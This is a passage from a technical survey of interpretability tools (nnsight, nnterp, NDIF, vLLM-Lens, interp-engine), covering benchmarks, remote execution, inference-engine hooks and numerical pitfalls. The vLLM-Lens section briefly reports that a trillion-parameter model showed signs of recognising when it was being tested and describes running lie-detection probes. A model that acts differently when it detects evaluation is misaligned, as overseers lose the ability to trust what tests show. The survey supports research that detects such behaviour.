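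`.save()` marks a value to keep after the block ends. Python frees everything else, which limits memory use because a single trace can access many large tensors. Saving does not make a copy, so if the user saves a layer's output and then sets it to zero in place, the saved tensor contains zeros too. Calling `.clone()` before `.save()` prevents this.

Several other features build on the same mechanism:

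- Separate `invoke` blocks inside one trace put several prompts through the model in a single pass, and each block sees only its own rows of the batch.
- A `with ....backward():` block gives access to the gradient at any activation, which is what attribution patching requires.
- Modules can run out of their normal order. Applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream after a middle layer gives a logit lens, a reading of what the model would predict if it stopped there.
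- `tracer.iter` loops over the steps of text generation. The open-ended form `tracer.iter[:]` keeps waiting for another step, so the code after the loop never runs. A fixed range such as `[:5]` avoids this.

The switch from tuples to plain tensors also affects older nnsight code. The first example in the 0.6.2 README, `model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:] = 0`, still gives the right result for one prompt, but with a batch of two it now changes only the first.

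### Reaching inside a module

Ordinary hooks can't reach the attention pattern in many models. They can in GPT-2 because its standard attention code passes the pattern through a dropout module, and Wu reads it in pyvene as `h[10].attn.attn_dropout.input`. Llama's code calls dropout as a plain function, so there is no module to hook.

nnsight's `.source` solves this by rewriting the module's forward method so that every operation in it gets its own access point. Printing `model.transformer.h[0].attn.source` shows the code with a name beside each operation. One of them is `attention_interface_0`, the call that returns both the mixed values and the attention weights. The user can then write:

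```python
with model.trace(clean):
    attn = model.transformer.h[5].attn
    pattern = attn.source.attention_interface_0.output[1].save()
```

This still requires eager attention. The names also come from Hugging Face's source code, so a new release of Transformers can break an experiment by renaming a function.

### nnterp: one set of names

nnsight keeps each model's own module names, so the line that patches GPT-2 at `transformer.h` fails on Llama. Dumas wrote nnterp as a thin layer over nnsight to fix this. Its class `StandardizedTransformer` renames the modules of every supported model to a scheme close to Llama's:

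| Part | GPT-2 | Llama | nnterp |
|---|---|---|---|
| list of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `layers` |
| attention in a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `self_attn` |
| final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` |

The original names still work, and nnterp adds accessors such as `layers_output[5]`, which always give the residual stream, whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor. The patch becomes `model.layers_output[5][:, 6] = row` on every supported model. The token index can still differ, because Llama's tokenizer prepends a beginning-of-text token, which moves the patched name from index 6 to 7.

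The library includes ready-made versions of common methods. Dumas gives this example of steering, where `v` is the steering vector:

```python
with model.trace("Hello, how are you?"):
    model.steer(layers=[5, 10], steering_vector=v, factor=1.5)
```

An extra argument limits the change to chosen tokens. nnterp runs a set of validation tests whenever it loads a model. The paper lists 26 compatible model classes, though access to attention patterns is unfinished for four of them. nnterp does not yet have standard names for queries, keys, values or MLP neurons, so users who need those have to go back to nnsight and the original code.

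### A speed comparison

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four of the libraries on one machine with four H100 GPUs. They measured how long each took to load a model and to patch activations for a single batch of 32 prompts. The prompts came from the indirect object identification dataset, whose sentences resemble the John-and-Mary example. The times are in seconds:

| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
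|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converts the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this the one exception to otherwise similar results, but TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT2-XL. It was the fastest by a small margin on the two larger models. For Llama, its extra loading time over nnsight is about the time it takes to patch 44 batches, which is inconvenient for someone who often restarts a notebook but negligible in a long sweep.

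The test covers one simple operation, and both nnsight and TransformerLens have changed their designs since. TransformerBridge leaves the weights unchanged by default, so the loading gap has probably narrowed. pyvene's good result applies only to a plain patch, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supporting complex intervention schemes makes it less efficient.

### Choosing a library

Because the speeds are so close, the type of experiment is a better basis for choosing a library. baukit is enough for a short script that reads or edits a few layers, and a newcomer can learn it in minutes. pyvene is the natural choice for training an intervention with DAS, working on a recurrent network or publishing an intervention for others to load. nnsight suits experiments that don't fit a ready-made type, use networks other than language models, or need values computed inside a module. It is also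 the one to use for models too large for the researcher's own hardware, since the same trace can run on NDIF's servers or on top of vLLM.

nnterp saves the most work when a researcher wants to check a finding about whole layers across several transformer families. TransformerLens is more convenient for studying individual heads or reading the weights directly, because it gives every model the same layout at that level of detail. Researchers can also combine some of these tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that pyvene can run as a layer over nnsight, and Wu's tutorial includes a section on running it through NDIF.

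## Running experiments on models too large for one machine

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. Many data-centre GPUs have 80 GB of memory, so the parameters alone need at least eleven of them. Storing activations takes more memory. The model's residual stream is 16,384 numbers wide and passes through 126 layers, so saving it after every layer takes about 4.1 MB per token, or 4.1 GB for a text of a thousand tokens.

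Owning enough GPUs doesn't solve the whole problem. Engineers usually spread a model this size over several GPUs with tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of every weight matrix. For an MLP with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a nonlinear function f, two GPUs can divide the work like this:

W₂ f(W₁x) = B₁ f(A₁x) + B₂ f(A₂x)

A₁ and A₂ are the top and bottom halves of W₁, and B₁ and B₂ are the left and right halves of W₂. Each GPU computes one term, and then an operation called all-reduce adds the terms and gives both GPUs the total. A hook inside the MLP on one GPU receives the activations of only half the neurons. A hook just before the all-reduce receives a vector as long as the MLP's output, but it contains only one of the two terms. For example, if the terms are (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the hook on the first GPU receives (3, 1), although the MLP's output is (2, 3).

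Researchers who don't want to write code for this themselves can send their experiments to a shared service that already runs the model, or use an inference engine with added hooks.

### A request to NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps open-weight models loaded on its own GPUs and runs nnsight experiments that users send over the internet. This is the John-and-Mary patch on Llama 3.1 405B, where `mary` and `john` are the token numbers of the two names:

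```python
with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace(clean):
        row = model.model.layers[60].output[:, 7]
    with model.trace(corrupt):
        model.model.layers[60].output[:, 7] = row
        logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
        diff = (logits[mary] - logits[john]).save()
```

nnsight downloads only the model's configuration from Hugging Face and builds a "meta" version on the user's computer, with all the modules and shapes but no weights. Model developers control who can download from their Hugging Face pages, so a user without permission to download Llama can't send NDIF a request for it either.

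Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens in the original design once nnsight has sent the intervention graph:

1. NDIF's web server puts the graph in a shared store and adds the request to a queue.
2. A router passes the request to the group of GPUs that runs the chosen model. The first part of that group, shard 0, sends the graph to the others, and all of them wait until each has the complete graph.
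3. The shards run the model together. When the user's code needs an activation that lies in pieces on several GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces into a full tensor, runs the code on it and splits the result up again.
4. Shard 0 collects the values that the user marked with `.save()` and puts them in the store. It then notifies the user's computer, which downloads them.

The third step gathers the partial vectors, so code that reads the MLP's output gets the full vector. In the small example, that vector is (2, 3), no matter how many GPUs hold the model.

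The code above sends back only `diff`, a single number. The session keeps `row` on the server between the two runs, so the user doesn't have to download it and upload it again. A user who saved the stream after every layer for a thousand tokens would download 4.1 GB, which takes over a minute at 60 MB per second. It is therefore faster to compute the final measure on the server.

### Keeping users apart

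Several people use the same loaded copy of a model, so one person's edits must not affect another's run. Under the original design, NDIF applies a user's edits only while it runs that user's graph and leaves the model's own computation unchanged. Users can't modify the shared parameters, so they work with a copy when they need to change them.

Anthropic's Garcon, the internal tool that inspired TransformerLens, let researchers run arbitrary code on the server that held the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes it unsafe for users to share an instance of the model, so each Garcon user needed a separate one. For a model the size of Llama 405B, ten users would need at least 110 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, instead of eleven for a shared instance.

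Petals, an earlier public system, spreads a model's layers over computers that volunteers contribute. Sharing is safe because researchers run their own code on their own machines. To edit the residual stream, a researcher receives it from the volunteers' computers, changes it and sends it back. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens on a model as wide as Llama 405B, that means about 21 MB in each direction. At 60 MB per second, the transfers take 0.7 seconds per patch, or 88 seconds for a sweep that patches each of 126 layers once. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of Petals and NDIF over a network of about that speed. The two systems took similar times for ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because the activations stayed on the server.

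NDIF has since moved towards Garcon's flexibility. In June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced a version of nnsight that can run any code inside a trace, replacing the recorded operations of the original design. This makes experiments easier to write and debug, but arbitrary Python is much harder to make safe than a fixed list of tensor operations. nnsight's technical guide therefore includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote execution, so an experiment that works on a laptop may need changes to run on NDIF.

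Users who share a model may also have to wait for each other, as the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested ran requests for the same model one at a time. They simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users, each requesting the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt of up to 24 words. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, and response times became less predictable. Real requests can take much longer, since a session can contain a whole training loop. The team planned to batch prompts from several users.

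### When the remote service is faster

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also timed activation patching on OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta that range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They compared a machine of their own, with four H100 GPUs, with the same experiment on NDIF. The task was one batch of 32 prompts, and the times are in seconds:

| OPT model | Own machine: load | Own machine: patch | NDIF: set up | NDIF: patch |
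|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 350M | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1.3B | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 30B | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

In the reported tests, the remote service NDIF is faster than loading a model from scratch for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, as measured by the total time for a single batch. At 66 billion parameters, the user waits 3.2 seconds with NDIF and 25.6 seconds with a model loaded from scratch.

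NDIF saves time only because the user doesn't have to load the model. Patching itself is slower on NDIF at every model size, usually by about half a second, because of the communication with the server. If each remote batch is a separate request, a user who loads the model once locally catches up with NDIF after 28 batches for the 66B model and 11 for the 6.7B model. A long sweep over a small model is therefore better run on the researcher's own GPU. For the large models, the speed comparison matters less than the fact that most researchers don't have four H100s.

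### What NDIF offers

A June 2026 copy of NDIF's home page lists four models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", while Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 were "warm". Hot presumably means that the model is loaded on GPUs, and warm that it is kept in ordinary memory. The hardware is consistent with this reading. The same page lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each, all part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The H200 machine has 1,128 GB of GPU memory (141 GB per GPU), which is enough for Llama 405B (810 GB) or DeepSeek R1 (about 671 GB, since DeepSeek released it at roughly one byte per parameter), but not for both at once. According to *Delta Hardware and Network*, published by NCSA, the centre that runs Delta, each H200 machine also has 2 TB of ordinary memory, which can hold both. Each A40 machine has 192 GB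 of GPU memory, enough for Llama 70B.

The permanent list is short and, by late 2026, old, since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In autumn 2025, NDIF began a pilot that lets users load other Hugging Face models, and its site now offers deployment on demand, including checkpoints. An earlier version of the model list also included gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and FLUX.1-Schnell, which generates images. Because the selection changes, nnsight's `ndif_status()` function reports which models are available.

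NDIF's service is free, but *The Fabric* limits it to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for the probe-training library lmprobe, says access is restricted to people based in the US, but a researcher in Berlin who works with a group in Boston should qualify under NDIF's own wording. Anyone can run nnsight on other hardware, and the server code is public, so a university could host its own copy. People who don't program can use Workbench, a web page that runs some standard experiments on NDIF's models.

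It is hard to tell how much research depends on the service. On its home page, NDIF credits itself and nnsight together with more than 110 published papers, but its separate page for research using NDIF listed 32 in April 2026. The larger figure probably includes many papers whose authors ran nnsight on their own machines.

*eDIF* (2025) proposes a European counterpart to NDIF, the European Deep Inference Fabric, and describes a pilot deployment. Like NDIF, the service pools GPUs and preloads models, and its stated aims include helping institutions that can't afford large-scale computing. It could also help researchers who can't use NDIF's computing resources because they have neither a US affiliation nor a US collaborator.

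### Why fast engines are hard to hook

Hugging Face Transformers, the library underneath most of the tools described so far, is convenient to hook but slow at generating text. If it processes two prompts together, and one answer ends after 20 tokens while the other runs to 500, the first prompt's place in the batch is wasted for 480 steps. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang give that place to a new request as soon as the first answer ends, a technique called continuous batching. They also use GPU memory more efficiently, so they can handle more requests at the same time.

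Inference engines break some assumptions in hook code. In Transformers, the residual stream has the shape [prompts, tokens, width], so `[0, 6]` is the seventh token of the first prompt. An engine joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, with the shape [total tokens, width], and the requests in the list change from step to step. It may also split a long prompt across separate passes.

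Some of the engines' other optimisations affect what a hook can read or change. vLLM delays the addition at the end of each layer to combine it with the next normalisation. It therefore passes two tensors between layers, a hidden state h and a residual r, whose sum is the residual stream. If h = (1, 0) and r = (4, 2), the stream is (5, 2). Adding a steering vector to h alone gives the right sum, but a hook that reads h gets only (1, 0), and a hook that sets h to zero leaves (4, 2) in the stream. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, describes this arrangement and edits the sum. In mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many MLPs but uses only a few for each token, the paper's hook waits until the engine has combined the experts' outputs.

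Engines also speed up generation with CUDA graphs. They record the GPU operations for one step and replay the recording, which saves the time Python needs to launch each operation. Python hooks don't run during a replay.

Many methods use the activations they read to change the rest of the run, so reading activations afterward is often not enough. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a serving system with built-in support for interpretability, gives the example of conditional steering. The code compares the residual stream at one layer with a stored vector and, if they match, adds another vector at a later layer to make the model refuse the request. The test and the edit must happen in the same pass, in the right order and at the right layers, while the engine serves other people's requests.

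By 2026, researchers had begun to solve parts of this problem. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) builds steering and the logit lens into tensor-parallel inference for Llama and Qwen models of up to 70 billion parameters. NDIF had already offered access to Llama 405B, and nnsight could run on vLLM with tensor parallelism, so the paper overstates the problem when it describes activation-level work on large models as effectively impossible with existing tools.

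### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, released vLLM-Lens in April 2026, a small plugin for vLLM that reads the residual stream and adds steering vectors to it. Users add an argument such as `output_residual_stream` or `apply_steering_vectors` to an ordinary generation request.

The plugin must work out which rows of the mixed batch belong to which request. vLLM already keeps this information for its own attention code, and the plugin reads it from there. Suppose that request A has a new prompt of ten tokens, B is in the middle of an answer and needs one more token, and C has a new prompt of five. The stream then has 16 rows. vLLM stores the boundaries between requests as the list 0, 10, 11, 16, together with the order of the request IDs. If only C asked for steering with a vector `v`, the operation amounts to this:

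```python
starts = [0, 10, 11, 16]            # A, B and C start at rows 0, 10 and 11
stream[starts[2]:starts[3]] += v    # rows 11 to 15 belong to C
```

At the next step, each of the three requests needs one token, so the boundaries become 0, 1, 2, 3 and C has only the row with index 2. Because the plugin looks up the boundaries at every step, one batch can contain a steered request, a request with a probe and a plain conversation.

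Tensor parallelism is simple to handle at this point in the network because, after the all-reduce, every GPU that shares a layer holds the same complete residual stream. vLLM-Lens therefore saves the stream from the first GPU only, but it must apply a steering vector on all of them to keep their copies identical. It compresses the saved activations without loss and keeps them in CPU memory until the request ends. vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens past the end of an answer, and the plugin discards their activations.

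To measure vLLM-Lens's speed, the developers generated 1,000 answers to prompts from the Alpaca dataset with OPT-30B on one GPU, saving the residual stream after one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers with hooks, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version at the time (0.6.3) and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no activations saved.

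These ratios apply to generating text from many prompts. In the earlier comparison by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, which timed a single patched batch, nnsight and TransformerLens took almost the same time on the two larger models. The developers of vLLM-Lens also caution that they ran everything on the cluster they had tuned their own tool for. They chose batch sizes for the Transformers-based libraries by starting at 512 and halving until the run fitted in memory, which can miss the best size by nearly a factor of two. The nnsight result was largely due to a problem its team was already fixing. In a provisional test with the corrected code, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. However, the benchmark applied the same operation to every prompt, and vLLM-Lens should have a bigger advantage when an audit mixes operations.

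The developers built the plugin mainly for very large models. They cite work by Read and colleagues, who found that Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed signs of recognising when it was being tested, although smaller models did not. To check that vLLM-Lens worked at this scale, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples, using machines with four H100s each:

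| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

Kimi K2.5 has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B but took 2.3 times as long, partly because it ran on eight times as many GPUs and partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Its weights would need 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter, but 16 GPUs of 80 GB have 1,280 GB in total, so this run must have used weights stored at lower precision.

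Models this large need pipeline parallelism as well, which places different layers on different machines. At the time of the release, nnsight's vLLM version didn't support it, and the developers of vLLM-Lens knew of no other tool that combined it with tensor, expert and data parallelism. (Expert parallelism spreads a layer's experts over several GPUs, and data parallelism runs several copies of the model.)

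### nnsight on vLLM, and interp-engine

nnsight's vLLM version gives up less flexibility. nnsight's release notes date a complete rewrite, with support for tensor parallelism, to December 2025. The user loads the model through a different class and states the number of GPUs, then writes a trace almost as before. An example in the notes generates 30 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B on two GPUs and saves the output of a matrix inside an MLP at each step, along with the logits and the sampled token. vLLM-Lens has no built-in access to that matrix. The module names and return values are vLLM's, though, so a trace written for the Transformers version of a model may need changes.

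interp-engine came out on 31 August 2026. It runs the analyses on Neuronpedia, a website where people browse and steer the features of language models. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, presents it as a way to get both speed and a wider choice of activations. The engine uses vLLM by default and adds 34 hook points with the same names in every architecture it supports, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. They include attention activations and, for models that have several parallel residual streams, each of those streams. This brings TransformerLens's main convenience, one set of names for all models, to a production engine.

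More hook points take more memory, so the project has a calculator for choosing hardware. In Lin's example, the user selects Qwen 3.6-27B, the residual stream and attention activations, and the fastest mode, which needs extra GPU memory. The calculator returns the smallest single GPU with enough memory, an estimate of how many requests it can serve at once, and the code to load the model.

Lin reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, measured as total output over many requests. In a demonstration that ran one of Neuronpedia's analysis tools on the same model, the speed-up was about seven times. Someone working on one prompt at a time should expect a speed-up closer to seven times than 40. Plain vLLM is also much faster than Transformers, so neither figure shows how interp-engine compares with vLLM-Lens or the current nnsight.

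### Three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

Training a sparse autoencoder requires activations from a lot of text. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company collected them from Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model from Moonshot. Goodfire wanted the residual stream after one layer for 3 billion tokens, which would have taken 347 days at 100 tokens per second.

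Goodfire kept its changes to SGLang small by limiting what its version had to do. It collected activations only during prefill, when the model processes existing text. The model can process all the tokens of that text in parallel, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time. CUDA graphs mostly help with generation, so Goodfire didn't need to support them. It also captured the residual stream just after the all-reduce at the end of a layer, where each GPU already has the complete vector.

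The next difficulty was getting the activations off the GPU without slowing the model down. Goodfire's version does this in stages:

- The model's own run only copies each activation into a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast, and adds a short record of where it came from to a queue.
- A separate thread waits until that copy is complete and moves the data to ordinary memory.
- Another thread sorts the data into documents, compresses it and writes it to disk.

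The sorting has to undo the engine's batching. If SGLang cuts a document of 10,000 tokens into chunks of 4,096, the row with index 100 in the third chunk is the document's token with index 2 × 4,096 + 100 = 8,292. A mistake would leave the vectors intact but attach them to the wrong tokens, and any latent labels later derived from the data would be meaningless.

The modified engine processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, ten machines could finish the job in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would take nearly a week on the same hardware. The compressed result took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. Goodfire used it to train a sparse autoencoder, then used the autoencoder's latents to steer the model as it generated its reasoning. The steering code was built on the same modified engine.

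### Speed against reach

The fastest tools give access to the fewest points inside a model. vLLM-Lens and Goodfire's harvest both use the residual stream at the end of a layer, which exists in nearly every architecture and is complete on each GPU. That is enough for probes, steering and training SAEs on the stream. But to find out which attention head moved a name from one position to another, a researcher needs activations from inside the attention module, and a fused attention kernel never stores the full attention pattern. interp-engine shows that developers can add many more hook points to vLLM while keeping most of its speed, but they have to build and check each one.

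Attribution patching needs gradients, so it isn't available on vLLM or SGLang, which are built to run models forwards and don't keep the intermediate values that a backward pass needs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give examples of remote experiments on NDIF that compute gradients and train small added modules inside a 70-billion-parameter model.

A researcher who wants to run a probe over 100,000 generated answers should use a vLLM-based tool on rented GPUs. NDIF or nnsight with the ordinary Transformers code is better for tracing a circuit through individual heads of Llama 70B, though each run takes longer. A sensible way to combine them is to develop the experiment on a small model with full access, then use a fast engine to test whether the result holds in the newest and largest models, as far as the available hook points allow.

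## How the tools can give wrong numbers

An interpretability tool can return a wrong number without raising an error. Its version of a model may compute slightly different values from the original, or an update to another library may change what a line of code reads. Sometimes the code works as its author intended, but the paper leaves out a choice that determines the result.

### Rounding

Researchers often run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, the only numbers it can represent are even integers. If an entry of the residual stream is 300 and a layer adds 0.9, the nearest available value to 300.9 is 300, so the layer's contribution disappears. The order of the additions matters as well:

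(300 + 0.9) + 0.9 = 300

300 + (0.9 + 0.9) = 302

In the second line, 301.8 rounds up to 302. The gap between neighbouring numbers in this range is 0.25 in float16, the other common 16-bit format, and about 0.00003 in float32. Most entries of the stream are much smaller than 300, and smaller numbers have smaller gaps between them. But GPT-2 and many other models have a few dimensions with very large values, and adding a small steering vector may leave those values unchanged.

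Two programs can run the same weights and get different activations. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and the rounding error depends on the order of addition, which varies with the attention kernel, the batch size and the number of GPUs. LayerNorm folding also rounds the weights a second time. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (2025) compares two copies of one model, converted in different ways. All 273 weight tensors matched, but the outputs of the 30 layers diverged increasingly with depth, which the author attributes to floating-point error. The weight comparison covered only saved weights, so it would have missed differences in values computed at load time, such as the frequencies that encode position.

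In *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a vLLM user lists log-probabilities that differ from those of Transformers by 0.001 to 0.002, enough to change the scores in the user's task. For three of the first four pairs, rounding the vLLM value to float16 gives exactly the Transformers value (for example, −13.970478 becomes −13.96875), so those gaps may come only from the number format of the final result. The values in the remaining pair, −0.478345 and −0.476074, are about nine float16 steps apart, so the two programs must have diverged before the final rounding.

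An error of 0.002 is harmless if a patch changes the logit difference by 3, but it can change the ranking of 144 attention heads whose separate effects are around 0.005.

Small errors can also grow when a model makes a discrete choice. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token to two of the eight experts in a layer. If the second- and third-ranked experts score 0.301 and 0.300, an error of 0.002 can swap them and send the token through a different MLP. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the error in Mixtral's logits in half precision. It recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise format. The standard deviation can be small even if the errors are much larger at a few tokens where the choice of expert changed, so the maximum error is worth checking too.

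### Batches and padding

Running a prompt in a batch can change its logits even if the other prompts are copies of it. A user of Llama 3 8B reports this in *Why do the value of logits change*. Copies have the same length and need no padding, so the likely cause is that the GPU adds the products in a different order for a larger batch.

Running prompts of different lengths together is a more serious risk. The software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, often on the left, and the model has to ignore these and count positions from the first real token. If either step fails, the model is effectively processing a different prompt.

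*Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel* (louislichen) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave different results for batched and single prompts in circuit-tracer, a library that builds attribution graphs (maps of which learned features influenced which others on one prompt). A proposed TransformerLens fix for left padding removed the mismatch in the plain model, but the mismatch returned when circuit-tracer replaced part of the model with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate an MLP.

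To distinguish a padding bug from ordinary rounding differences, a researcher can run a prompt alone, then in a batch with a copy of itself, then in a batch with a longer prompt. The change between the first and second runs shows the size of ordinary rounding differences. A much larger change in the third run points to a padding bug.

### Errors in reimplemented models

TransformerLens's own transformer code has needed many corrections. According to the release notes, version 2.8.1 set the correct rotary base for Llama 3.1 and added a notebook for comparing logits between models. Version 2.9.0 brought several models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face's Transformers library and fixed strange output from the Bloom family during generation. The changelog also lists fixes that made GPT-2 match Hugging Face's code exactly and restored a bias that the attention code had left out in 4-bit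 precision.

The rotary base shows why a short test can miss such errors. Llama encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key. In a head with 64 pairs, two tokens m positions apart differ in pair i by this angle, in radians:

angle = m · base^(−i/64)

Llama 3.1 uses a base of 500,000 for its rotary position embeddings, while Llama 2 uses 10,000. If a tool loads Llama 3.1 with the old base, the error in the rotation angles grows with the distance between tokens. For the dimension pair i = 16, the angle between neighbouring tokens should be 0.038 radians, but the old base gives 0.1. At a distance of 50 tokens, the angle should be 1.9 radians, but the old base gives 5.0. The model could therefore give plausible logits on a five-word prompt and fail on a page of text.

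### The change in Transformers 4.54

In Transformers 4.54, some layers began returning tensors instead of tuples, so `output[0]`, which had selected the whole residual stream, then selected only the first prompt's part of it. Most users never see what a layer returns, but interpretability code depends on it. The release notes gave little warning. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* mentions, under "Refactors", that the developers had moved the handling of optional outputs such as hidden states out of the model code, which is probably where the change came from. None of the six entries in the separate list of breaking changes is about what a layer returns.

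A change that stops the program is easier to deal with than one that silently gives wrong numbers. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0* warns that code calling `self.rotary_fn` inside an attention module will break, so a researcher who misses the warning will at least get an error.

Dumas reports that the tests in nnterp caught the 4.54 change on the first day. Each time nnterp loads a model, it checks that:

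- module outputs have the expected shapes
- attention weights sum to 1
- interventions change the model's output
- skipping a layer preserves causality

A shape test is well suited to catching this bug. For the John-and-Mary prompt, the old code would produce a tensor of shape [10, 768] instead of [1, 10, 768]. The intervention test could have passed, because overwriting `[:, 6]` in the two-dimensional tensor still changes the output, even though it replaces the wrong numbers.

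Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness. The residual stream has the same shape before and after an MLP adds its output, so a shape test would miss a name attached to the wrong point. Attention weights sum to 1 in every layer, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal that they came from the wrong layer.

A test with a known answer is stricter. Patching the seventh token before the first layer must give R = 1, and the faulty index, which copies only one number per token, would almost certainly give a different value.

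### Comparing engines

TransformerBridge includes a suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model. Larson says that every new adapter must go through the suite and that the results feed the library's public compatibility table. But matching logits do not prove that the hooks are in the right places, because an adapter could label the attention output as the MLP output and still produce the same logits.

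For interp-engine, Neuronpedia's vLLM-based tool, the developers compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and Transformers, and published the scripts so that others can repeat the comparison. Lin says the team found and helped fix several incorrect outputs in other engines, but the announcement doesn't name the engines or describe the errors, so researchers who used those engines can't tell from it whether their own results need checking.

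When tools share code, their agreement is weaker evidence that their results are correct. nnsight, nnterp and TransformerBridge can all run the same Transformers model, so they would all reproduce a mistake in that model's code. vLLM has its own code for most popular models, so its agreement with Transformers is better evidence.

### One circuit with many scores

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe performs a particular task. To measure its faithfulness, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's behaviour survives. For a task like the John-and-Mary prompt, the score can be:

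faithfulness = 100% × LD_circuit / LD_full

LD is the logit difference, averaged over many prompts. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and reported a score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the way of measuring it:

| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole components (nodes) | Much higher |
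| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, not only at those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the average activation | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its edges and token positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis ablates edges at specific positions. This test gave a median score well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues call concerning.

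The result in the last row of the table depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the original method gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the full model's difference is close to zero on some prompt, the percentage can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit did not match the model on many prompts despite the good average.

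These scores may all be calculated correctly, because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program instead of training. One model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only position information, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt of the same length changes nothing, so the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit under that test. But it does count if the test sets the value to zero, because that destroys the position information.

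This distinction affected an earlier comparison of circuit-finding algorithms. Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms that swap in activations from other prompts, but judged them against circuits that were correct for zero ablation, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and used reference circuits that were correct for the type of ablation being tested. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly.

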